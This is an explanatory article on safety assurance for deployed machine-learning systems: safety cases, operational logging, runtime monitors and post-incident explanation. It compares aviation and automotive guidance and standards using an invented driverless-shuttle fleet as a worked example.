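# Logging and post-incident explanation in the safety assurance of deployed machine learning systems

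## What are safety assurance, logging and post-incident explanation?

Safety assurance is the work of justifying the judgement that a system's risks are acceptable. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* uses the term for "all the activities and artifacts" behind that justification. In practice these are tests, analyses, reviews and the documents that report them. Forensic logging means keeping records that investigators have reason to trust and can later use to reconstruct what a system did. Flight recorders on large aeroplanes are a familiar example. A post-incident explanation is an account, given after an event, of why the system behaved as it did.

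Most safety assurance work happens before a system enters service, logging happens during service, and post-incident explanation happens after something has gone wrong. Engineers and regulators disagree about whether logging and explanation can help show that a system that relies on machine learning is safe to use, or only help find out why it failed.

In many safety-critical industries, the justification is a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) repeats Defence Standard 00-056's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The argument must be convincing, understandable and sound. Good test results alone do not meet this definition, because someone must also state what they are supposed to establish and why they establish it. A safety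 claim is a statement that can be true or false, typically one such as an upper limit on the rate of a failure. Evidence is any observation or analysis that bears on a claim, and the argument is the reasoning that connects them.

The environment belongs in the definition because a vehicle that is safe on a dry test track may be dangerous in snow. A safety case therefore covers only a stated operational design domain, the conditions in which the developer has shown the system to be safe. In its 2024 concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to define these conditions more formally than aviation has done until now, including how they depend on one another. For example, a developer might allow the system to operate in heavier rain by day than by night.

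### A worked fragment

The running example is an invented shuttle service. A town operates 50 low-speed driverless shuttles on a mapped route, each for 10 hours a day, for a total of 500 operating hours a day and 182,500 a year. A camera feeds a pedestrian detector, a neural network that its developer trained on labelled images and froze before the service opened. A separate, simple laser scanner with no learned parts applies the brakes if anything solid is close ahead. The operating domain is the mapped route at up to 18 kilometres an hour, in daylight or under street lights, without snow. The main claim of the safety case is that the fleet causes less than one harmful collision per 10 million operating hours.

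The part of the case that deals with pedestrians in a shuttle's path might look like this. All the numbers are fictional.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A pedestrian is in a shuttle's path at most twice per operating hour | Counts along the route before opening |
| The detector misses fewer than 1 in 4,000 of these pedestrians | Tests on labelled recordings from the route |
| When the detector misses someone, the laser scanner fails to stop the shuttle at most 1 time in 1,000 | Track trials with dummies; analysis of hardware failures |
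| At most 1 in 10 of the remaining encounters ends in a harmful collision | The speed limit; studies of low-speed impacts |

Multiplying two encounters an hour by 1/4,000, 1/1,000 and 1/10 gives one harmful collision per 20 million hours. If all four claims hold, this kind of accident accounts for no more than half the rate that the main claim allows. The other half is left for cyclists coming from the side, brake failures and any other hazards the full case has to cover.

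A careful reviewer would probably check the third row first, because its claim is about how the scanner performs when the detector has already failed. Heavy rain can blur a camera and scatter a laser beam at the same time. A track trial in fair weather, however many dummies it used, would not support the claim in the conditions that matter most, so the argument could fail even if the evidence were sound.

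### Why learned behaviour strains the method

In conventional engineering, designers start from what the whole vehicle must do, derive what each system and part must do, and explain at every step how the lower requirements cover the higher ones. With these links, a reviewer can trace a line of code to the requirement it serves. The FAA says that with machine learning "those links are broken". Training produces a large set of numerical weights used in basic arithmetic, and nobody can trace them to a higher-level requirement. Engineers can still trace the surrounding software and the chip in the usual way, but only as far as the definition of the network.

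In the shuttle, a hand-written detector might contain a rule about the height of objects, and a reviewer could ask whether the rule covers a person in a wheelchair. The learned detector has no written rule to check, but the reviewer can test it with wheelchairs or look for them among the training images.

Part of the difficulty arises before training. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) points to the lack of a clear, pre-defined specification against which to assess a machine learning system. Engineers can require that the shuttle detect pedestrians, but they cannot define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. In *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, a report on a seminar of safety engineers and machine learning researchers, Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues (2024) call this a "semantic gap" between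 the engineer's understanding of a task and the features of the data on which the model's decisions depend. They also observe that conventional hardware and software come with fault models, tested theories of how things break and therefore of what to check. No comparable theory exists yet for learned models. Engineers usually list each way a part can fail and what would follow, but the FAA warns that the anomalous behaviour of a learned component may not even be identifiable.

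EASA responds with what it calls learning assurance, which shifts scrutiny from code to the data sets, the training process and evidence that the trained model performs well on new data. At first, it will accept models trained on labelled data only in applications below the highest levels of criticality, partly because some of the methods needed for the highest levels are not yet available. The FAA looks to extensive stress testing of the learned component, with further tests of the surrounding system and aircraft. Both approaches rely less than earlier assurance did on reasoning from the design, and more on behaviour observed in tests before deployment and in operational data afterwards.

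### Three uses of recorded data

EASA distinguishes three uses of such data, which differ in who looks at the records and when.

The organisation that operates the system monitors whether people are using it safely and whether the organisation's own precautions work. In aviation, this monitoring is part of the operator's safety management system. The agency gives the example of flight data monitoring, which is the routine collection and review of parameters from flights. The town running the shuttles might count how often its remote supervisors override a shuttle and check whether extra training reduces that number.

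The developer uses data from day-to-day operation to assess safety continuously, looking for deviations from expected behaviour. EASA gives the example of drift, where the inputs in service may come to differ from the assumptions behind the original operating domain, and the model may then generalise less well. If a scooter-hire firm arrives in town, for instance, the shuttles' cameras will start to record people who stand upright and move at 20 kilometres an hour, and the training images contain few such people.

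Accident investigators use the records, together with other recordings, to reconstruct the sequence of events. EASA considers only official safety investigations here, which aim to prevent further accidents, not to establish individual responsibility. Courts and insurers may well want the same files, but EASA did not design the guidance around their needs. Crash-protected recorders are for this third use, and neither kind of monitoring requires them.

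One recorder may serve more than one purpose, and EASA often prefers a dedicated recording device to one inside the AI system. The overview at the start of the same paper lists only two purposes, treating the operator's and the developer's monitoring as one. This makes some sense, since operators and developers both monitor for problems that have not yet hurt anyone, whereas an investigation begins with an accident or a near miss.

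The concept paper is guidance, and it applies only to models that stay frozen after approval. EASA has since released a proposed third issue for comment, which extends the guidance to further techniques such as reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error. EASA has also proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act.

### Explanations for different people

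An explanation is supposed to show why the recorded events happened. EASA divides explanations by audience. Developers, certification authorities and safety investigators want a very detailed view of the model's inner workings. The person working with the system wants information that suits the task and arrives in time to be useful. For example, a remote supervisor of the shuttles needs to learn within seconds that number 17 has stopped for an obstacle on its left. An investigator working three weeks after a collision can spend days finding out why the detector gave a low score to a woman carrying an umbrella.

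An explanation can also cover either the whole model or a single output. Investigators mostly need explanations of single outputs. For image networks, a common tool is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Developers use the same tools before deployment to look for bias or unintended behaviour, so the technique alone does not determine whether an explanation is part of assurance or investigation.

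EASA, however, regards learning assurance as a prerequisite for explainability, which it considers impractical without prior confidence in the model's performance and intended behaviour. An explanation of the umbrella case would therefore build on the test evidence for the detector and could not replace it. Troubitsyna and colleagues found no consensus on the minimum requirements for an explanation for any audience. They suggested that it might be enough to be able to reproduce the behaviour within reason or to identify a root cause.

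### Logging and runtime monitoring

Logs and runtime monitors may share sensors and software, but they serve different purposes in a safety case. A log keeps data for later, while a runtime monitor checks the system as it operates and can trigger an intervention. EASA asks for monitors that check whether the inputs lie inside the operating domain, whether the outputs stay within expected performance limits, and whether the model's confidence in its outputs is high enough. The results must also be recorded. These checks can prevent harm only if a person or a backup system acts on them. The FAA is studying runtime assurance, in which a secondary system takes over when the main one cannot be relied on.

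The shuttle's laser scanner is a crude monitor that acts, and it has its own row in the table. Without the scanner, the detector would have to miss fewer than 1 pedestrian in 4 million, instead of 1 in 4,000, to keep the same collision rate. Removing the log would not change the product of the four numbers, because the log affects only what people know about those numbers and what they decide to do as a result.

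Monitors have drawbacks that logs don't. If a scanner triggers the brakes for every drifting plastic bag, the sudden stops will throw standing passengers to the floor. Troubitsyna and colleagues warn that monitors can over-constrain a system, that simple rules may be unable to check some learned components, and that designers still have no settled way to decide whether to follow the monitor or the model when they disagree. The FAA asks why the secondary system isn't the primary one if it can guarantee safe performance.

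### The dispute

One view holds that records serve only investigation. On the shuttles' first morning there are no records, so the people crossing the road depend entirely on work the developer has already finished. Even a complete log of a collision comes too late for the person hit. The closest position in official guidance is the FAA's on learned systems, whose models do not change in service. These systems can be assured during design and validation, and the FAA then accepts them without waiting for service records. In-service monitoring falls under a separate programme for continued operational safety. The FAA's position is much milder than that view, because the agency expects service records to reveal deficiencies quickly and to show how urgently they need correcting.

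The other view is that records are part of assurance. EASA places data recording inside the "AI assurance" block of its framework, beside learning assurance. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation regulators, EASA (2026) describes its approach as "life-cycle oriented". Troubitsyna and colleagues argue that the safety case of an autonomous system must change as field data comes in. In medicine, *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) proposes a framework for Britain's National Health Service that adds explanations of a model's outputs to the hazard log and the clinical safety case, and continues to monitor them after deployment. Whether the explanations are reliable enough for this use is a separate question.

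The two sides can agree on every fact in a log and still disagree about whether it is evidence against the safety case. Suppose a school opens on the shuttle route, and pedestrians now step into a shuttle's path six times an hour instead of twice. No component has failed and the detector works as well as it did at approval, but the calculated collision rate has tripled to 1.5 per 10 million hours, which is above the limit. On the first view, the approval was sound and the operator has a new hazard to manage. On the second, the first row of the table is now false and the safety case no longer supports its main claim, as the counts in the log show.

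## Why is evidence required before deployment if everything will be recorded afterwards?

People who hold that records serve only investigation argue that a log comes too late for the person hit. They also argue that the regulator has to judge future risk when it approves a service, before the service has produced any records. Fitting a recorder does not change that risk, they argue, because a system that perfectly logs everything it does could still be dangerous, and one with no log could be safe.

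This is reason enough to refuse a developer who wants to skip testing and record everything instead, but it is less clearly a reason to exclude records from safety assurance altogether.

### Testing the argument

A record can't prevent the collision it describes, but it may prevent a later one. All 50 shuttles run the same detector, so if shuttle 12 fails to register a woman with an umbrella on Monday and the laser scanner stops it in time, the other 49 may fail in the same way. The log can help prevent a collision only if somebody with the authority to change or halt the service reads it before one happens.

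A perfectly logged system may still be dangerous, as may a thoroughly tested one that failed its tests. Logs, like test results, count as evidence because of what they contain. A year of records with no missed pedestrians is evidence about the detector's miss rate, but having a recorder is not. Even a year without a miss often establishes less, statistically, than one would hope.

The point about timing is harder to answer. Logs and test results both describe the past, but test results are available when the decision to deploy is made, and logs from service are not. Engineers can also create rare and dangerous conditions on purpose in tests. Military and Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* lists equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data among the conditions that engineers evaluate before regulators approve aircraft software. For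 the shuttle, a technician can smear mud on the camera and pull a dummy across the track forty times in an afternoon. In service, a pedestrian might cross the track while the camera is muddy only once in several years, and that person would be at risk.

Work done before deployment also makes it possible to interpret the later records. The pedestrian count after the school opened is recognisable as a problem only because the developer had already written down a limit.

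### What approval takes for granted

The main reply to the argument is that approval rests on assumptions about the operating domain, some of which nobody can check until the service is running. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, gives this problem a mathematical form. He writes the safety requirement on a learned component as a contract. For every input *i* that satisfies a set of assumptions *A* about the operating domain, the component's output *M(i)* must satisfy a set of guarantees *G*:

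A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)), for all i

Nobody can prove this for every possible camera image, so in practice the requirement is a probability. Let *P(i)* be the probability of meeting input *i* in the operating domain. The component is acceptably safe if

(sum of P(i) where both A and G hold) ÷ (sum of P(i) where A holds) ≥ AC

where *AC* is the lowest acceptable probability of success. For something as complex as driving, Burton points out, nobody can ever know *P* perfectly. Developers instead count the failures in a test sample and divide by the number of test inputs, which treats every input as equally likely. The result is only as good as the match between the sample and the road.

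To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the shuttle's detector misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 in dry weather and 1 in 1,000 in rain, and 10 per cent of the test encounters are in rain. The measured miss rate is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.00019, or about 1 in 5,300, which is within the claimed limit of 1 in 4,000. If 30 per cent of encounters in service happen in rain, the rate rises to 0.00037, or about 1 in 2,700, and the claim is false even though the detector hasn't changed. The claim holds only while rain accounts for less than a sixth of encounters.

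A defender of the original argument could rightly answer that the developer should have looked up the local rainfall before opening. But no count made before opening can measure changes that the service itself causes. For example, once the townspeople learn that the shuttles always stop, some may step out without looking. The FAA's research questions include whether a designer can adequately describe the environment in which a system will operate.

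A regulator can make monitoring a condition of approval. The operator must then monitor from the first day, and the regulator considers that duty when judging future risk, before any records exist. The value of monitoring can be roughly estimated, because the expected extra harm from a wrong assumption is the excess accident rate multiplied by the operating hours until someone corrects it. The new school on the shuttle route adds one expected harmful collision per 10 million hours. If the town notices and responds within ten days, the fleet will have run 5,000 hours and the expected extra harm is 0.0005 collisions, compared with about 0.018 if nobody notices for a year.

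The same calculation shows the limits of a monitoring duty. Suppose the detector had a fault that made it miss one pedestrian in four. Even with the laser scanner working as claimed, the fleet would have a harmful collision about every 20,000 hours, or 0.25 expected collisions in the same ten days. Monitoring can reduce how long an error lasts, but ruling out errors that do serious harm within days takes work before deployment. A monitoring duty may therefore justify opening with some remaining uncertainty about the route, but not with an untested detector.

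### Four categories of evidence

Burton traces failures back through their causes to decide what work is needed before deployment. A gap in the training data or a poor choice of model leaves a weakness in the trained model. Certain inputs trigger that weakness and produce a wrong output, which becomes a safety failure if nothing later in the system compensates for it. For the shuttle, the training images might contain too few umbrellas, so the detector misses a person under one on a rainy afternoon.

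His first category of evidence is direct measurement of how often the whole machine learning system fails on a sample of inputs. Because a sample never covers the whole domain, he adds studies of the model's weaknesses, including which conditions trigger errors, how small an input change can cause one, and how the errors are distributed. Scattered errors in single video frames may be easy to filter out, while the same number of errors in consecutive frames could make the system miss a pedestrian for a full second. Methods that explain a model's outputs can support these studies, as far as they are reliable.

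The remaining two categories concern remedies. Operation-time measures are runtime monitors and similar safeguards, such as comparing results with radar or slowing down in bad weather. The evidence for them is the proportion of dangerous errors they catch. Developers use design-time measures, such as better training data or a narrower operating domain, when the other evidence is insufficient. Burton thinks that one category alone will usually not be convincing, and that for many applications no combination will be enough unless the developer also restricts what the system is expected to do.

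Developers can produce the evidence in Burton's operation-time category before anyone rides in a shuttle, by measuring how well a safeguard works. Despite its name, the category does not consist of service records. Burton's scheme therefore comes close to the view that assurance finishes before deployment. However, he says that a safety case also needs an argument that the assumptions are valid and stay valid in operation, though he does not develop this argument.

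### The York method, stage by stage

That further argument fits within AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a University of York method for building a safety case alongside the machine learning component. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) say in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that successful use of machine learning in safety-related tasks depends on assuring it before deployment. They illustrate AMLAS's six stages with a self-driving car that has to recognise stop signs.

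In the first stage, scoping, safety engineers start from the hazards of the whole car and decide what the detector must achieve. They might take a careful and competent human driver as the standard, set a tolerable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, and divide it by the number of signs in that distance to get the tolerable chance of missing each one. The camera sees each sign in many frames, so a single bad frame need not matter. In the example, the detector must find a stop sign in 95 per cent of frames once the car is within 80 metres, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1 per cent of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. The evidence from this stage is the safety requirements and the descriptions of the car and its environment that justify them. Records from an earlier version could supply the number of signs per 1,000 miles.

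In the safety requirements stage, developers translate these figures into terms they can use to train and test a model. The example uses mean average precision, a score that combines how many signs the model finds, how many of its detections are right and how well its boxes fit the signs. The score must be at least 0.90 across stated levels of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage. Expert review or simulation must then show that the translation preserves the original requirements.

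In this example, a detector that found the sign in only 92 per cent of frames, with no false alarms and well-placed boxes, would score about 0.92 and pass, despite falling short of the 95 per cent required for safety. A reviewer can find that gap with simple arithmetic before the car is driven, so it should not be left to be discovered on public roads. Records from earlier vehicles are more useful at this stage for deciding how much fog and glare the list should include.

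In the data stage, developers justify what the data must contain and check that the data sets comply. The images should be relevant to the operating domain, accurately labelled, balanced between types of sign and complete enough to cover the listed conditions. The example's photographs come from Germany, so someone must remove the signs that British roads don't have. There are too few pictures of heavy rain, so the developers add synthetic ones. Recordings from a trial in real rain could fill the same gap if the trial car's camera was similar enough. The set of images used for verification must stay independent of the people building the model.

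During learning, the developers train and test many candidate models and keep a development log of their choices and the reasons for them. The log is part of the pre-deployment evidence because it records the developers' decisions rather than the car's behaviour. In the example, they start from a network already used in an autonomous truck because they expect the truck's road scenes to be similar to the car's. The truck's safety record does not count as evidence for the new detector, which needs its own test results.

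Operational data has its clearest use in verification. The independent test images deliberately over-represent hard cases, and Paterson and colleagues include combinations known to have troubled human drivers or previously deployed autonomous systems, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. A problem recorded in one system thus becomes a test that the next must pass before approval. Verification produces the test results, a justification of the test data and, where mathematically feasible, formal proofs. Developers can use a tool called DeepCert, for example, to calculate how much simulated fog the model can handle before its score drops below the limit. They must then argue that fog in normal operation stays below that level.

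Deployment moves the model into the car. The car's computer may need a lighter software library that stores the model's weights less precisely, so the developers repeat their verification tests on that hardware. They also log their assumptions about the equipment and the inputs the model will receive. The safety case now includes a claim that a process running throughout the system's life will deal acceptably with any violation of those assumptions. Before deployment, a regulator can examine the plan for that process and ask who will look at which records, how often, and what they may do in response.

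Paterson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of monitoring in this plan. Online monitoring checks the component against its requirements at runtime, while offline monitoring looks for changes that make the requirements themselves unsuitable. Their example is a decision-support tool for diagnosing prostate cancer, which was in clinical trials and clinical use. Deployment revealed hazardous conditions that the design work had missed, including cases where the tool's positive classification was correct but its map of the tissue had too few markings. A test of classification accuracy would have counted these cases as successes. The discovery prompted a review of the hazard analysis from the scoping stage.

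This is good evidence that operating a system can reveal a missing requirement, though it is a single, briefly reported case. The paper mainly sets out a method, and its open questions include how to build monitoring that keeps the requirements and the verification evidence valid throughout a system's life.

### Operational data as evidence in its own right

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which offers a more recent template for AI safety cases, reviewed 112 studies and sorted evidence into seven families. One is operational and field data, which includes logs, drift reports and audit trails. The other six are tests and user studies, benchmarking against other systems, quantitative risk models, expert judgement, formal proofs, and analysis of a model's internal mechanisms.

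The template sets three quality conditions for this family: the data should be recent, the records authentic, and each record traceable to a version of the system. Traceability matters a great deal for products built on another company's language model because, as Lee and colleagues note, the supplier may update the model without notice. A month of logs showing no problems could then describe a version that has since been replaced.

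Lee and colleagues' worked examples also show records supporting a decision about a new system. In one, a developer infers that a new language model is safe because people have used its two previous versions safely for more than a year and it does at least as well as they did on safety benchmarks. The inference is weak if the new version can do things that the old ones couldn't, because neither the year of use nor the old benchmarks would have tested those abilities. Lee and colleagues warn that generalising from observed results cannot guarantee future behaviour.

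Few developers so far seem to link safety claims to operational monitoring and to decisions based on it. At most 10 per cent of the reviewed studies did so. Even where a template includes a category for such evidence, the developer still has to supply it and show which claim a given log supports.

### How aviation divides the work

The FAA separates design-time assurance from in-service monitoring. Before a learned system is accepted, its developer must consider the range of operating conditions it will meet throughout its life. If the environment later moves outside that range, the continued operational safety programme deals with the change, as it would for conventional equipment.

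For the shuttles, this would mean that the in-service programme handles the new school. One could object that schools do open in towns, and that a developer who must consider the product's whole life should have allowed for one. Whether the developer should have done so affects who made the mistake, but the operator has to do the same thing next either way.

Evidence required before deployment is treated separately from records made afterwards more because of timing and responsibility than because of the records' value. The FAA credits aviation's safety record partly to managing risks in service, alongside testing and disciplined engineering. It also wants companies to start with less critical applications, such as experimental aircraft and small drones, and to use that experience to work out how to assure more critical ones. Service experience can therefore shape later approvals even when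 it played no part in the first. If a developer uses service data to train a new version, that version must go through assurance before release.

The line between evidence required before deployment and records kept afterwards is much harder to draw for systems that keep learning in service. Nobody can approve each version in advance, because new versions arise during use. The FAA says that assurance would have to cover the learning process or be built into the operating environment, and that new regulations might require active performance monitoring or repeated certification. It treats these systems as a research topic and gives them lower priority.

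A joint industry standard is supposed to supply the detailed process for learned systems in aviation. SAE International, a US-based standards body, calls it ARP6983, and its European counterpart EUROCAE calls it ED-324. The two bodies do not appear to have published it as of early October 2026. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by their joint committee, gave June 2026 as the target. The committee was then working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and planned a second for March 2026. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) opened the draft to wider comment in August 2025, and its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists the standard as under development. EUROCAE has set a target of June 2027 for a companion document of supporting information.

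The committee's outline of the seventh draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in service. It excludes functions above design assurance level C, the middle of aviation's five levels, because the committee wants to limit the risk from a novel technology. Under the outline, a deployed model is software and is either "correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. A qualified model may still have open problem reports, which are records of unresolved defects.

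The outline gives in-service data no role in reaching that verdict. It is a short set of slides on a draft, so the finished standard may cover more. The outline fits well with the FAA's division, in which the developer qualifies a fixed model and other procedures deal with what happens in service. A verdict with only two outcomes is harder to reconcile with Burton's mathematics, in which the same fixed model can meet its target in one mix of weather and miss it in another.

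European rules are unfinished as well. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA has yet to respond to public comments on its first proposed AI regulations, and a second proposal will apply them to individual parts of aviation. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) describes the American and European approaches as complementary but different, and says they may have to coexist if regulators cannot harmonise them. For now, the FAA and individual companies work out the required evidence project by project.

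## What must be recorded to reconstruct what a system did?

To reconstruct what a system did, investigators need to know the inputs the model received, its outputs, and what other components and people did before and afterwards. No recorder captures all of this, so designers have to choose what to record before they know what incident will occur.

Suppose that on a wet afternoon the laser scanner stops shuttle 12 half a metre from a woman with an umbrella. The detector never reported her. Nobody is hurt, and the developer wants to know what went wrong.

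| Record | Question about the near miss |
|---|---|
| Input, as the model received it | Was the woman visible in the image that reached the detector? |
| Output and confidence | Did the detector miss her completely, or score her just below the reporting threshold? |
| Model and software version | Which network was running, and which test results apply to it? |
| Configuration | What was the threshold that day? |
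| Synchronised time | Did the scanner brake before the detector had time to report her? |
| Human actions | Had a remote supervisor just restarted the shuttle or dismissed a warning? |
| State of other components | Was the lens wet, or was the computer dropping frames? |

The image that reaches the model often differs from the one that leaves the camera, because other software crops, shrinks and brightens it on the way. If a fault in that software turns the image of a woman on a wet street almost black, the camera's own video will still show her clearly. An investigator who has only the video may then blame the model rather than the faulty software.

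Confidence scores matter because a detector typically proposes many possible objects and the software discards those that score below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the woman scored 0.48, a slightly lower threshold would have found her but also caused more false alarms. If she scored 0.02, the developer probably needs more training images of umbrellas. A log that lists only the reported pedestrians would look the same in both cases.

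The clocks that timestamp a system's records need to agree closely. A shuttle travelling at 18 kilometres an hour covers 5 metres a second, so a difference of 0.2 seconds between its camera's clock and its scanner's can put its reconstructed position off by a metre. The same difference can also reverse the apparent order of two events.

A missed pedestrian is hard to log because the detector produces no detection to record. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft standard on logging from the European standards body CEN, defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not occur. The simplest way to apply this to the shuttle is to save the detector's output for every frame, even when the list of objects is empty.

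### EASA's objective EXP-09

Under objective EXP-09 of EASA's 2024 concept paper, the applicant, usually the developer, should provide the means to record and retrieve the operational data needed to explain afterwards how the system behaved and interacted with its user. The paper lists five "anticipated means of compliance", which describe how an applicant could meet the objective.

Under EXP-09-1, recording should begin automatically before or when the system starts to operate, continue while it operates, and stop automatically when or after the system stops. Nobody then has to remember to switch the recorder on, and it is already running when something goes wrong.

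Under EXP-09-2, operators and developers should be able to use routine monitoring to detect deviations from expected behaviour and determine the nature, time and severity of each one. They should also be able to reconstruct the inputs and outputs during the deviation and, as far as possible, before it, and to follow trends over longer periods. EXP-09-3 adds timely and complete access for the people entitled to the data, with tools and documentation for converting it into a readable form and a way to process some of it automatically. If the shuttle's files open only in the developer's own software, the town can't do its share of the monitoring.

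Under EXP-09-4, investigators of an accident or incident should be able to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs accurately, identify any unexpected behaviour that helps to explain the event, and tell when communication or cooperation between the system and its user had deteriorated. EASA notes that this may require voice recordings or images of the user's workstation. For the shuttles, that would mean saving what the remote supervisor's screen displayed. Investigators could then check whether the supervisor ignored a warning and may need training, or never received it because the display needs improving.

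Under EXP-09-5, recorded data must remain available to investigators. The recording technology should retain data for long periods without power, and aircraft need a crashworthy memory and a way to find it. Investigators also need tools to recover data from damaged memory and convert it into a readable form.

EASA judges whether records are adequate by their purpose, and leaves the applicant to work out which items to record. The five means of compliance do not mention the model's version, its configuration or synchronised clocks, although investigators need a common time to put events in order. Aviation's existing records of what is installed on each aircraft may cover the version. The operator of a shuttle fleet that downloads new software overnight would be wise to record the version in the log itself.

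Detecting a deviation is also harder than EXP-09-2 suggests. A recorder can easily flag a detector that stops producing outputs, but a detector that produces an empty list while a woman stands in the road looks normal until someone compares its output with the laser scanner's or looks at the camera image.

### Recorders for cars, robots and AI systems in general

Engineers have built or proposed several kinds of recorder, and the umbrella incident is a convenient way to compare them.

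Most new cars carry an event data recorder, usually inside the unit that controls the airbags. It saves a few seconds of data around a crash, such as speed, braking, seat-belt use and airbag deployment. Recording is usually triggered by an airbag deployment or a change in speed of at least 8 kilometres an hour within 0.15 seconds. In December 2024 the US road safety regulator adopted a rule that lengthens the record before a crash from 5 seconds to 20 and raises the rate from two readings a second to ten.

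Such a recorder would save nothing about the umbrella incident, because there was no crash. It might well have saved nothing even if the shuttle had hit the woman, because a 3-tonne vehicle that strikes a 70-kilogram person at 18 kilometres an hour slows by only about 0.4 kilometres an hour, a twentieth of the threshold. United Nations rules add a trigger for pedestrian-protection devices such as pop-up bonnets, but only on vehicles that have them. The recorder suits crashes that are violent for the occupants, and it does not record what a camera or a neural network detected.

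The data storage system for automated driving has a different purpose, which is to show whether the person or the machine was in control. UN Regulation No. 157 requires one in cars that can keep their lane without the driver's input. The system logs each time the automation switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or has a severe failure. It timestamps each entry to within a second and stores an identifier for the software. On shuttle 12, it would confirm that the automation was active and that it braked hard. It would not show why the detector missed the woman, and a timing error of one second could misplace the shuttle by 5 metres.

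Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka came closer to what the developer needs in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017). They proposed that robots and autonomous systems should continuously record sensor data and relevant internal status, as a flight recorder does. They called the recorder "ethical" because they wanted it to help establish accountability as well as causes. If the internal data included the detector's discarded scores, investigators could distinguish a woman who scored 0.48 from one who scored 0.02. Designers would still face a difficult choice about how much sensor data to keep.

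The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) are preparing standard 24970 on logging for all kinds of AI systems. The draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), requires organisations to choose which events to detect and log according to risk, and to document their reasons, but it does not prescribe a device. A typical entry contains a timestamp, a source identifier, an event-type code, the data itself and perhaps a severity level. The documentation must also justify the accuracy of the timestamps and specify how the system reacts if the log runs out of memory.

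VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from a German engineering association, summarises the draft's clause on what logs must capture. Much of the clause covers error codes, error messages, failed operations, retries and recovery steps. These are useful for conventional software faults, but the detector raised no error when it missed the woman. The draft also lists unusual inputs, inputs from outside the intended domain, drift and human interventions as triggers for logging. Whether any of these triggers would have caught the umbrella incident depends on which monitors the developer had fitted.

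ISO/IEC acknowledge in the draft's introduction that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. Developers should therefore expect to revise what they log after the first few incidents, and preferably after the first few near misses.

The standard is nearly finished. ISO/IEC put the draft to a vote between November 2025 and February 2026, and Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported on 5 June that it had just become a final draft, the last stage before publication. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards body DIN, already numbers it ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but still lists the German version as a project. CEN's own logging standard, which builds on ISO/IEC's and links it to European law, went out for comment in May 2026. Both European texts are planned for publication in mid-2027.

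CEN has a narrower aim than EASA. For the purposes of the EU's AI Act, it defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system matched the approved version and stayed within its intended purpose. Shuttle 12 could pass that check, since it was running the approved detector on the approved route. EXP-09 requires enough data to explain the behaviour, so the developer would also have to keep something that helps explain why the detector missed her.

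### How much to store

The sensors on one shuttle might produce 1 gigabyte of raw data a second, or 36 terabytes in a ten-hour day. A list of detected objects, with a type, position, speed and confidence for each, might need only 100 kilobytes a second, or 3.6 gigabytes a day. For the fleet of 50 shuttles, recording the raw data would take 1,800 terabytes a day, and recording the object lists would take 0.18 terabytes.

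The object lists can show when the detector first reported a person, where it placed them and whether the shuttle then braked. Because the detector produces the lists, they are least useful where it is wrong. Investigators can't tell from them whether the detector missed a person, whether a reported pedestrian was really a signpost, whether mud covered part of the lens, or whether a newer version of the detector would have done better. They also couldn't produce a saliency map for the umbrella incident, because there would be no image to highlight.

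A useful middle option is to record every image exactly as the detector receives it. If the detector receives ten colour images a second, each 640 by 480 pixels with one byte for each of the three colours, this comes to about 9.2 megabytes a second, or 330 gigabytes a day, which is about 1 per cent of the raw data. These recordings would not reveal a fault in the software that shrank the images, and they might be too coarse for testing a future detector that uses sharper ones. Ordinary video compression would save more space, but it alters pixels, so investigators could no longer be sure they were giving the detector the same input.

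A developer could also store an explanation of each output instead of the input. In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) examined 85 open-source machine learning projects and found that developers do not normally log such explanations, such as SHAP values, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to an output. They recommend logging these values. The projects already used or discussed tools for responsible AI, so logging in other projects may be worse, though few of those studied are likely to be safety-critical products. For the shuttle, keeping the input and the exact model version seems better, because investigators can then compute SHAP values later, or use a different method if SHAP turns out to be unreliable.

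### Continuous and triggered recording

Recorders can also save space by keeping raw data only around certain events. The shuttle records continuously into temporary memory, overwriting the oldest data. When an event triggers the recorder, it saves, say, the previous 30 seconds and the next 10, or 40 gigabytes. If the figures in the safety case are right, the fleet's detectors miss about 91 pedestrians a year. Saving all those encounters would take about 3.7 terabytes, a tenth of what one shuttle produces in a day.

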